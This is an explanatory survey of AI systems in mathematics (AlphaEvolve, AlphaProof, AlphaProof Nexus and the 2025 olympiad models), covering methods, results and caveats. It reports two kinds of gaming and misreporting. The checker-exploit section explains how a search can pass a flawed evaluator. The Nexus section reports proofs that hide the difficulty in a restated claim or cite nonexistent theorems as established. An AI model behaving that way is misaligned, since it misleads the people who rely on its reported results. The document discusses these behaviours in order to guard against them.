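Another exception is a 47-multiplication scheme that AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found in 2022. It works only in arithmetic with just two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0.

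Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve was the first method, after 56 years, to multiply 4x4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. However, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar complex-valued result in November 2024. They add that, according to later work by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, no change of coordinates turns one scheme into the other. AlphaEvolve's scheme was therefore not a copy of Kaporin's. But Kaporin seems to have reached 48 six months earlier, which weakens the case for calling it a new value for complex matrices.

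### Removing the complex numbers

Davis doubted that the 48-multiplication scheme had practical value. Most applications use real numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. The scheme could therefore need from 50 to 144 real multiplications on real matrices, depending on how many of its products were complex.

Dumas and colleagues removed this objection later the same month. They used the fact that a change of coordinates turns one scheme into another with equally many multiplications. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

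(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W,

because V and V⁻¹ cancel. The question was whether some choice of U, V and W would leave only rational coefficients, meaning whole numbers and fractions.

They found that AlphaEvolve's scheme is highly symmetric. A group of 32 symmetries generates all 48 products from two of them, with one yielding 16 and the other 32. They therefore only needed to find a change of coordinates that made the two starting products and four basic symmetries rational. The resulting scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2, and the same technique removed the complex numbers from the 63-multiplication scheme. Moran and colleagues showed that Kaporin's scheme has no such rational version. AlphaEvolve's output therefore did lead to something new, although people took the last step.

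Fewer multiplications do not automatically save time, because the scheme also needs many additions. Strassen's formulas use 18 additions and subtractions, and a full recursive calculation takes about 7n^2.807 operations. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives about 8.19n^2.792 for one version of its rational scheme. On those figures, it needs fewer operations than Strassen's only when the matrices have more than about 38,000 rows, though both schemes have faster variants.

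The 2026 version also reduces rounding errors, a common weakness of fast matrix multiplication. By one standard measure, the bound on its error grows as n^2.335, compared with n^2.772 for Strassen's scheme, though Strassen's is slightly better by another measure. In tests on random matrices, the new version was almost always more accurate.

### More than 50 open problems

The goal in each mathematical problem was to find an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known object in about 75 per cent of cases, beat it in about 20 per cent, and fell short in the remaining 5 per cent or so. Many of the matched records may already be the best possible. The team started every search from a simple or random construction.

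One of the results AlphaEvolve improved concerns the autoconvolution of a function f, which at t is the integral of f(x)f(t − x) over x. The goal is to make the autoconvolution's peak as low as possible when f is never negative, is zero outside an interval of length ½ and has a total area of 1. If f has the constant value 2 on that interval, the peak is 2 × 2 × ½ = 2. People had found functions that lower the peak to 1.5098, and AlphaEvolve found one that lowers it to 1.5053.

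The best-known improvement is in the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The true maximum could be as high as 868, according to Davis.

Some other gains were tiny. The bound in Paul Erdős's problem about how much two sets of numbers must overlap fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The improvement was larger for packing small hexagons inside a large one, where the large hexagon's side fell from 4.000 to 3.942.

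Davis counted 13 improved problems, seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. Davis was unsure whether the improvements mattered to mathematics, and found two earlier papers on the kissing problem more interesting. One of those papers reached 592 spheres by studying symmetric arrangements in general, and its method could apply elsewhere. AlphaEvolve added one sphere without providing a theory. Results of this kind belong in the second grade of this reference's novelty scale.

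Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who suggested the problems, as saying that "we can now quickly test potential inequalities for counterexamples". Tao adds that the tool can support a belief about which object is the best, and so make a rigorous proof easier to find. On this view, if AlphaEvolve cannot beat the conjectured best object, mathematicians have some reason to try to prove that nothing can, although the failure is not itself a proof.

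*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a longer account of the mathematical experiments by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), cites work that used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on approximation for two problems. One is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The other is splitting a network into groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Finding the best solution to either problem can take impractically long, so people look for efficient methods that come close. The new results limit how close such methods can be guaranteed to come.

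### Exploits in numerical search

The risk of a program exploiting flaws in the checker is greater for AlphaEvolve than for FunSearch's cap set search, because many of AlphaEvolve's problems involve decimals, distances and curves, where a checker is more likely to make mistakes.

Suppose a checker for the kissing problem calculates distances approximately and, to allow for rounding, accepts two spheres of radius 1 whose centres are 1.999999 apart. The centres should be at least 2 apart, so an arrangement with slightly overlapping spheres would pass. Such errors matter because some records differ by very small amounts. In the overlap problem, the whole improvement was two millionths, so a checker that tolerated errors of one hundred-thousandth could not confirm it.

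Using whole numbers avoids this difficulty. If the longest vector in a list is no longer than the distance between the closest two, then any two of the vectors point in directions at least 60 degrees apart, which is what spheres need to avoid overlapping. In three dimensions, the twelve vectors with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and one equal to 0, such as (1, 1, 0), meet this condition because each has squared length 2 and the squared distance between any two is at least 2. They prove that 12 spheres fit, and the check requires no rounding.

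In the autoconvolution problem, a checker that measured the peak at a thousand sample points would miss a high, narrow spike between two of them, and a search could exploit this by producing functions with such spikes. Allowing only step functions, which are constant on equal short intervals, prevents this. The autoconvolution of a step function consists of straight segments that meet at known positions, so the checker can find the exact peak by taking the highest value at those positions.

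*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts put significant effort into such precautions over many months. They had to discover hidden constraints and adjust the scoring until it guided the system towards valid solutions. This suggests that first versions of an evaluator often left something out.

### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

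Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. One task was to assign incoming jobs to machines. This resembles bin packing in which each item has two sizes, one for processors and one for memory. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if most of its processors are idle. Engineers call this idle capacity stranded.

AlphaEvolve produced a short rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine the score

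−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score is better. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ. The rule therefore prefers a machine where the job uses similar shares of both resources.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 free processors and 16 free gigabytes, both shares are one half, and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 free processors and 64 free gigabytes, the shares are one half and one eighth, and the score is −4.875. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. The second would have had 2 processors and 56 gigabytes left, and much of that memory might have been stranded.

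The team tested the rule in three stages. During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on past snapshots of Google's workloads. The team then ran the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the rule Google was using. Finally, Google introduced the new rule across all its data centres and found that it recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The new rule could not assign a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranked machines that the existing scheduler had approved.

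The last stage matters most, because a rule can do well in a simulator by exploiting simplifications that the real workload doesn't have. The team preferred the rule to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because the rule performed better and partly because engineers could read and debug its few lines of code.

### Faster kernels and simpler circuits

A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on a specialised chip. One kernel used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models, multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and details of the chip, and engineers had written a rule to choose it.

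AlphaEvolve evolved a better rule for dividing up the kernel's work, using running times measured on real chips. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for testing. On average, the kernel was 23 per cent faster with the new rule than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. The rule changes only how the work is divided, so the kernel still computes the same product. The process took days, whereas engineers would have needed months.

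In another test, AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had generated for running a trained model. Engineers don't normally edit such code by hand. The system made the central calculation, called attention, 32 per cent faster and the surrounding steps 15 per cent faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each edited version with the original on random inputs. This check could miss errors on rare inputs, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

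The gain in chip design was smaller. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Software used later in the design process independently found the same simplification.

These cases also show that AlphaEvolve has been used on languages other than Python, though Davis saw no sign of this. The circuit was written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and the attention test used a compiler's internal language.

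The engineering gains are improvements on Google's own earlier code, which is a different kind of baseline from a published mathematical record. Anyone can try to beat a published record, sometimes for decades, and anyone can check a new claim. Only Google's own engineers had tried to improve its scheduling rule, and they had limited time and many other duties. The 0.7 per cent gain shows that they had left room for improvement. It doesn't show that nobody had found a similar rule, because another company could already have been using one in private. The gains are still valuable, and real use is good evidence that they exist.

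### How much work people put in

Davis asked Google DeepMind for information that the first paper left out. The paper described the 13 problems with improved answers but not the others, which made the success rate hard to interpret. It also omitted how much staff time and computing each result took, and how many settings the team had tried. AlphaEvolve has many settings, and Davis noted that finding good ones can take a lot of experience.

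The larger study answered part of this. *math discovery at scale*, Tao's blog post about it, links to a public repository with the prompts and a record of how the outputs evolved. Other researchers use the repository; *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, cites a version from July 2026. The post also groups AlphaEvolve with older optimization tools, which adjust an input to raise or lower a score. As with FunSearch, people still had to choose the problem and write the evaluator.

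Novikov and colleagues say that their method often needs less tailoring to each problem than earlier approaches. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes months of adjustment, which suggests that the amount of tailoring depends on the problem. For most matrix sizes, including 4×4, the team started from a simple program, but in a few cases they got better results by building their own ideas into it.

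Programmers outside Google have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on five of nine test problems, which suggests that the approach does not depend on Google's particular models or code. The comparison used AlphaEvolve's published scores, so the two systems may have had very different amounts of computing power.

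### Results in 2026

In 2025 Davis objected to the word "scientific" in the title of the AlphaEvolve paper. Davis saw no evidence that the system would help any science outside mathematics, and called the range of problems it could handle remarkably narrow. A year later, in May 2026, Google DeepMind published a list of uses that was much longer:

| Use | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
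| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | The same Google software before the changes |
| Planning power flow in electricity grids | Workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | The same neural network before the changes |
| Simulating molecules on a quantum processor | Ten times less error | Circuits from conventional optimization |
| Storing data in Google's Spanner database | 20% less redundant writing | Google's earlier rules |
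| Planning routes for the company FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient routes | Earlier, heavily optimized solutions |
| Simulating molecules at the company Schrödinger | About four times faster | The company's earlier software |

AlphaEvolve had also become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. One of its circuit designs went into the next generation of chips, and Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called it counterintuitive but efficient. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve helped with several of Erdős's problems and found better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. One larger network that avoids the pattern is enough to raise a lower bound, and a program can check that network much as it can check a cap set.

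The list shows that Davis underestimated the range of uses. It is weaker evidence of scientific discovery, because in the scientific examples AlphaEvolve improved the software or circuits researchers use, and any discovery about genes or molecules would come from the researchers' later experiments. Google DeepMind gives no details of how it tested these gains, and most of the baselines are again private. The quantum circuits come closest to an outside test, since Google ran them in experiments on its Willow processor.

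## AlphaProof: learning to prove theorems by trial and error in Lean

AlphaEvolve's language models stayed the same during a search while the programs they wrote improved. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, uses the other form of the propose-and-check loop, in which the model itself learns from the answers that pass. It writes proofs, and Lean checks them. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method sixteen months later in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

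### Proving as a game

After each tactic that a user enters, Lean shows what remains to be proved. The following three tactics prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
                   -- goal: Q ∧ P
  constructor      -- goals: Q and, separately, P
  exact h.2        -- goal: P
  exact h.1        -- no goals
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and h names the assumption that P and Q both hold. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal in two. The next line proves Q by citing the second half of h, and the last line proves P by citing the first half. Lean then displays "No goals", which means the proof is complete (*The Shape of Math To Come*, 2025). If the user had typed `exact h.1` right after `constructor`, Lean would have reported an error, because h.1 proves P and the current goal was Q.

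Hubert and colleagues treat this process as a single-player game. A position consists of the current assumptions and goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when Lean accepts a complete proof. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts toward the score. The proof above scores −2 because it loses one point for `constructor` and one for its two branches, which are each one tactic long. This scoring encourages the system to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

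AlphaProof plays the game with a method adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for chess, Go and shogi. A chess player has to commit to each move, but a proof search can return to any earlier position and try something else. AlphaProof therefore explores a single tree of positions until it finds a proof or reaches its search limit.

### Training on human text and human proofs

A language model with 3 billion parameters, called the proof network, proposes tactics for a given position and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

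The team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, for roughly 50 passes. They left out all Lean code so that the network could not memorise formal proofs of the later test problems.

The network then learned Lean from Mathlib. The team extracted about 300,000 examples from the library's human-written proofs, each pairing a position with the tactic the author used there. The network was still learning by imitation, training to predict that tactic from the position. It also began learning to estimate how many steps a position needs, using the lengths of the proofs.

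### Turning a million problems into 80 million statements

AlphaZero could practise chess without limit because every game starts from the same position. But a system that learns to prove theorems needs many statements to practise on, and people had written far too few in Lean. The team produced more by autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language.

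The translator was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini wrote more explanations in the same style, which gave about 7,000 training examples. The translator then practised on problems that already had a correct translation. A new translation counted as correct if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to the expert's version, and adding the translations that passed expanded the collection to about 70,000 examples.

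The team ran the translator repeatedly on about a million problems and kept many different translations of each, for a total of about 80 million formal statements. This took around 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), more compute than any other stage of AlphaProof's own training.

Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60 per cent right overall, with 81 per cent in algebra, 77 per cent in number theory and only 33 per cent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. A faulty translation might omit the condition that a number is positive. Such errors did little harm in training, because the result was still a precise claim, and Lean could check a proof or disproof of it.

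The statements also did not need to come with proofs. But for problems that ask for a value, the team collected plausible answers, because in Lean the answer has to be part of the theorem statement.

### Learning by proving and disproving

The main phase of reinforcement learning repeated four steps:

1. A scheduler chose a statement and told the system either to prove it or to disprove it, at random and with equal probability. It favoured statements that were new or that the system solved only some of the time, and it dropped any that the system had disproved.
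2. The system searched for a proof. Its budget started at 250 rounds of search and grew after failures, up to 16,000.
3. If Lean accepted the result, the positions and tactics along the successful path went into a pool of training examples. The team discarded failed attempts.
4. The network trained on a mixture of 90 per cent examples from the pool and 10 per cent human examples from Mathlib.

In each round of search, the system follows promising moves from the original statement to a position it has not yet explored. The network suggests six tactics for that position, and Lean runs them. The system discards the tactics that fail and merges those that lead to the same position. It then uses the network's estimate for the newly explored position to update the values of all the moves that led to it.

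To decide which move to follow, the system picks the one with the highest value of

0.99^(d − 1) + c · w · √N / (n + 1).

Here d is the estimated number of steps left after the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of times the search has tried this move. The weight w depends on the probability the network assigns to the move, and c controls how widely the search explores. The first term is 1 if one step remains and about 0.91 if ten remain, so it favours moves that seem to lead close to a finished proof. The second term shrinks each time the search tries a move, which makes the search more likely to try moves it has neglected. When a goal has split into several parts, the system tends to work on the one that looks hardest, since the proof fails if any part does.

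This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days. The network became much better at guiding the search as training went on. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past olympiad problems with 300 rounds of search, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more rounds.

### Training on variants of a single problem

If AlphaProof hasn't solved a problem, it can train again, focusing only on that problem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning because it happens after the system receives the problem.

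Gemini first writes variants of the problem in Lean, guided by 791 examples of problems paired with variants. It may simplify the problem, generalise it, suggest an intermediate result or look for an analogy. For a problem about all whole numbers n, a variant might cover only even n. Another program makes small, systematic changes to the assumptions and goals. Promising variants become the starting point for more, over up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands of variants.

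A copy of the trained network goes through the same reinforcement learning, using only the variants and the original problem. As before, nobody needs to know which variants are true, because Lean checks every proof and disproof. Solving easier variants changes the network's parameters and may teach it techniques that the original problem needs. Training on a problem stops as soon as the system proves it.

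Hubert and colleagues cite as an inspiration the mathematician George Pólya's advice that people use a similar approach. But AlphaProof needs an enormous amount of practice, and the largest published runs used an average of 500 TPU-days per problem.

### The 2024 olympiad

The team stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed to state olympiad geometry problems, so the team gave the one geometry problem to AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that combines a language model with a program that derives geometric facts.

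| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |

Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four solutions under the official rules and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42 points, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). This was the top silver-medal score, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Only five contestants solved problem 6. Gowers called the system's ability to find a non-obvious construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

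AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training for each problem it solved, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Krywko (2025), in *DeepMind's latest*, also points out that AlphaProof earned only 21 of the points by itself, one fewer than the 22 needed for a silver medal.

Human experts also contributed substantially by translating the problems into Lean. Problem 5 was so hard to express that they had not managed it by the end of the first day. In a side experiment, however, the automatic translator correctly formalized problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved.

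Those three problems ask contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers to each problem, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each one in a ten-minute search.

The correct answer to problem 1 is the even whole numbers. A natural guess, "all whole numbers", fails for α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. AlphaProof eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98 per cent for problem 2, but only 7 per cent for problem 6. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number with a certain property, and ruling out a wrong value can require much of the full solution.

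### Results on other problems

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on three collections of older problems. miniF2F contains problems from high-school competitions. The olympiad collection has 258 past problems, without geometry, and the Putnam collection has 189 from an undergraduate contest. The table gives the percentage solved and the average computing used per problem:

| System | Computing | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
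|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| AlphaProof, search only | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| AlphaProof, test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| AlphaProof, test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Not stated | 88.9 | Not tested | 5.3 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from 2025, was the strongest of the earlier systems in the comparison. Its miniF2F score may not be directly comparable to AlphaProof's, because the AlphaProof team had corrected faulty statements in that collection. The gap on the Putnam problems is far too large for such differences to explain.

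The paper's main comparisons vary the amount of training and computing rather than removing components one at a time, so the value of test-time training remains uncertain. The smaller test-time training runs used 100 times as much computing as the longest search in the table, and the larger ones used 1,000 times as much. On the olympiad problems, search alone gained 10.5 percentage points when its computing budget grew 360-fold. If it had kept improving at the same rate per doubling, it would have reached about 56 per cent with 500 TPU-days, close to the 58.3 per cent that test-time training achieved. Search may well level off before then, but the table includes no search run that large.

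With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76 per cent of the olympiad problems in number theory and 73 per cent in algebra, but only 20 per cent in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so AlphaProof probably had fewer faithful translations to practise on there, which may explain part of the difference.

The team removed from the training statements material that closely resembled the test problems. They acknowledge that the earlier training text may have included ordinary-language solutions to old problems. The 2024 olympiad is stronger evidence in this respect because its problems were new.

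### What came from people

One of AlphaProof's shortest published proofs solves a 2020 olympiad problem. Four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 add up to 1, and contestants had to show that

a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d · (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) < 1.

The proof in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues has two main steps. AlphaProof first cites a Mathlib theorem that compares two kinds of average, which implies that a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d is at most a² + b² + c² + d². This leaves an inequality between polynomials. AlphaProof passes it, along with a few expressions to try, such as (a − b)³, to `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for proofs of such inequalities.

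AlphaProof found the combination, but people had already proved the theorem and programmed the tactic. Other proofs in the supplement are long and hard to read. One, for a Putnam integral, includes a separate case in which no real numbers exist. Lean accepts unnecessary steps as long as they are valid, and a penalty for each tactic does not make a proof clear.

AlphaProof's training method weakens the argument for an imitation ceiling because it contradicts the first premise, that training rewards a model only for matching what people write. In the main phase, nine out of ten training examples came from proofs that AlphaProof had found. The network still learned to predict the next tactic, as it had when it imitated people, but most of the tactics were now its own, and the system kept them because they worked.

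Human work still shaped what AlphaProof learned. People wrote the text for the initial training, the Mathlib theorems, and the million problems. They had chosen those problems because they were interesting and, in most cases, solvable, so AlphaProof did not have to determine what was worth proving. Training also used the human proofs throughout. The main phase had a million training steps with 4,096 examples each, so the network trained on each of the 300,000 human examples more than a thousand times on average.

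The olympiad results fall in the first grade of this reference's novelty scale because the problem setters already knew how to solve the problems. The system did better on problem 6 than nearly all the contestants, but it had far more time.

Hubert and colleagues describe further limits. The training probably costs more than most academic groups can afford, and days of computing per problem is too slow for ordinary use. Competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research often requires new ones. They consider developing a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful to be an open research question.

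### AlphaProof as a tool for research

In 2026 another Google DeepMind team used AlphaProof on unsolved problems. In their system, AlphaProof Nexus, the much larger model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof outline in Lean and AlphaProof tries to fill in the gaps (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*).

In one run, AlphaProof proved three of the four intermediate claims in an outline but failed on the last. Gemini broke that claim into smaller ones, and AlphaProof proved everything that remained. The full system solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per solution, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. These results go beyond the first grade because nobody had known the answers. A later section discusses the Erdős problems.

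Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler systems on the nine solved Erdős problems. AlphaProof alone solved none of them. Gemini, working with Lean but without AlphaProof, solved all nine. The full system, which also used evolutionary search, cost two to five times less than Gemini with Lean on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others.

This comparison is limited evidence about AlphaProof's training method. AlphaProof ran with a small search budget and without test-time training, so the test did not measure what the full system that competed in 2024 could do. The full system had already solved all nine problems. Even so, the comparison suggests that a general model with access to Lean can now do much of the work that once needed a specialised prover.

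The mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus found even its failed attempts useful, because Lean had checked the finished parts and they could concentrate on the gaps. In these attempts, the system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved claim that restated the original in slightly different words, even when prompted not to. In other cases it relied on nonexistent theorems that it presented as established. Lean marked such proofs as incomplete.

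Other provers have also caught up with AlphaProof on competition problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam contest. Several systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, as the next section describes.

Autoformalization has moved from translating statements to translating whole proofs. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude completed a project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, producing about fourteen million lines of Lean.

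AlphaProof now helps people find mistakes in formal statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove them, and when it succeeds, it has usually exposed an error in how the statement was written. Contributors have fixed 291 such errors, found by various methods. A mistranslated problem was just another exercise in AlphaProof's training, but in this collection it could lead people to believe an open question had been settled.

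## The 2025 olympiad gold medals

At the 2025 olympiad, two language models, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model, solved the same five of the six problems. Each scored 35 of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. They worked from the official problem statements, wrote their proofs in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed Lean versions of the problems and two to three days for each proof. No proof assistant checked the language models' answers during the 2025 contest, so people had to judge whether the proofs were correct.

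### Who graded the proofs

Google entered the olympiad officially. The coordinators graded Gemini's proofs by the same criteria they use for students' papers, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

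Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) explains that OpenAI did not enter the olympiad but tested its model on the same problems and announced its result first. Three former olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on a score, according to an announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

OpenAI's graders probably worked without the official marking schemes. Evan Chen's *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) describes how the organisers write these before the exam to fix how many points each kind of partial progress earns. Joseph Myers, one of the two mathematicians who marked AlphaProof's solutions, had pointed out on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, that the schemes are not public and that a proper comparison with students requires them. Not having them probably made little difference here, because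 OpenAI's model had five complete proofs and no claim to partial credit on the sixth problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), an analysis of both companies' solutions, describes the five proofs as free of logical gaps.

About one in ten of the 630 human contestants won gold, and five had perfect scores, according to Dawn (2025). The models therefore performed at the level of the top tenth of a highly selected group, but below the best students.

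### What the companies disclosed

Luong and Lockhart say that Google trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques on data that included theorem proving. Google also gave the model a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and general hints for approaching olympiad problems. During the contest, the model explored several possible solutions in parallel and could combine them before answering.

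OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and extra computation while the model worked on a problem. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted on Lean Zulip, said the company had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data, and the model used no tools and looked nothing up during the test. About two months earlier, the olympiad's organisers had invited OpenAI to take part in a Lean version of the contest.

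Neither company said in its announcement how much computing its model used, how many solutions the model attempted or exactly how it chose one. They also did not explain how they rewarded proofs in training, so outsiders cannot tell whether they used a proof assistant or another automatic checker there. The organisers confirmed that Google's answers were correct but did not validate the system that produced them.

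The missing details affect the comparison with students. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. This resembles letting a group of students work separately and hand in only their best paper. For a fair test, Myers required that the AI, not a person, choose among its attempts.

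MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, has described one way to make that choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already available to the public, wrote 32 solutions to a problem and then compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The winner became its answer. If only one of the 32 is correct, it has to win five comparisons in a row. If the model picked the correct solution in 90 per cent of comparisons, that solution would win 59 per cent of tournaments (0.9^5). At 99 per cent, it would win 95 per cent of them.

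With four such tournaments per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on two others, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that a model's judgment can partly replace a checker, although MathArena had only anecdotal evidence of how much the tournaments helped. Other developers have since published more detail. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system from the chip company NVIDIA, which entered the 2026 contest with versions of a model trained separately to write, verify, grade and refine proofs in ordinary language.

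### The systems that used Lean

Two other companies worked on the 2025 problems in Lean. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, entered Seed-Prover by official invitation. The company's research group, ByteDance Seed (2025), reported that Seed-Prover fully solved four problems in three days and received 30 points, a silver-medal score. Harmonic, an American start-up, used Aristotle to solve five problems, which would be worth 35 points. The main text of its technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), gives no running time.

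As with AlphaProof, people translated the problem statements for both systems, a language model suggested candidate answers, and a separate program handled geometry.

Seed-Prover writes a whole proof at once, divided into lemmas, which are smaller results that lead to the main one. If Lean rejects part of the proof, the model revises it using the error messages and the lemmas that passed. For the hardest problems, it follows a longer procedure, which *Seed-Prover* (2025) sets out:

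1. The model proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice.
2. It tries to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and adds those it proves to a pool of lemmas.
3. It uses the proved lemmas to propose further conjectures. After several days, the pool contains thousands of facts.
4. It ranks the lemmas, favouring relevant ones that were hard to prove, and tries to build the full proof from a few hundred of the best.

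Aristotle starts with a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into lemmas, and translates their statements into Lean. A search similar to AlphaProof's then builds the formal proofs step by step. If some lemmas remain unproved, the language model revises the list and the search starts again. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle trains on its own attempts at the problem.

Translating a proof into Lean can expose mistakes that are easy to miss in ordinary language. In one draft for problem 4, Aristotle confused a sequence that falls at some point with one that keeps falling. It kept the main idea and fixed the error while writing the Lean proof. The gold-scoring models from Google and OpenAI did not have this check during the contest.

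The table compares the results with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The ratings measure difficulty for people, and 50 is the highest.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | Gemini, OpenAI's model and Aristotle | Seed-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics | 5 | Solved | 2 points; proved after four more days |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved | Solved in 2 seconds |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved | Solved in three days |
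| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved | Solved in three days |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved | Solved within a day |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Unsolved | Unsolved |

Problem 1 was the easiest for people but took Seed-Prover the longest of the five it eventually solved. Exactly n lines must cover all the points in a triangular array with n points along each side. Contestants have to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) shows that the answer is 0, 1 or 3.

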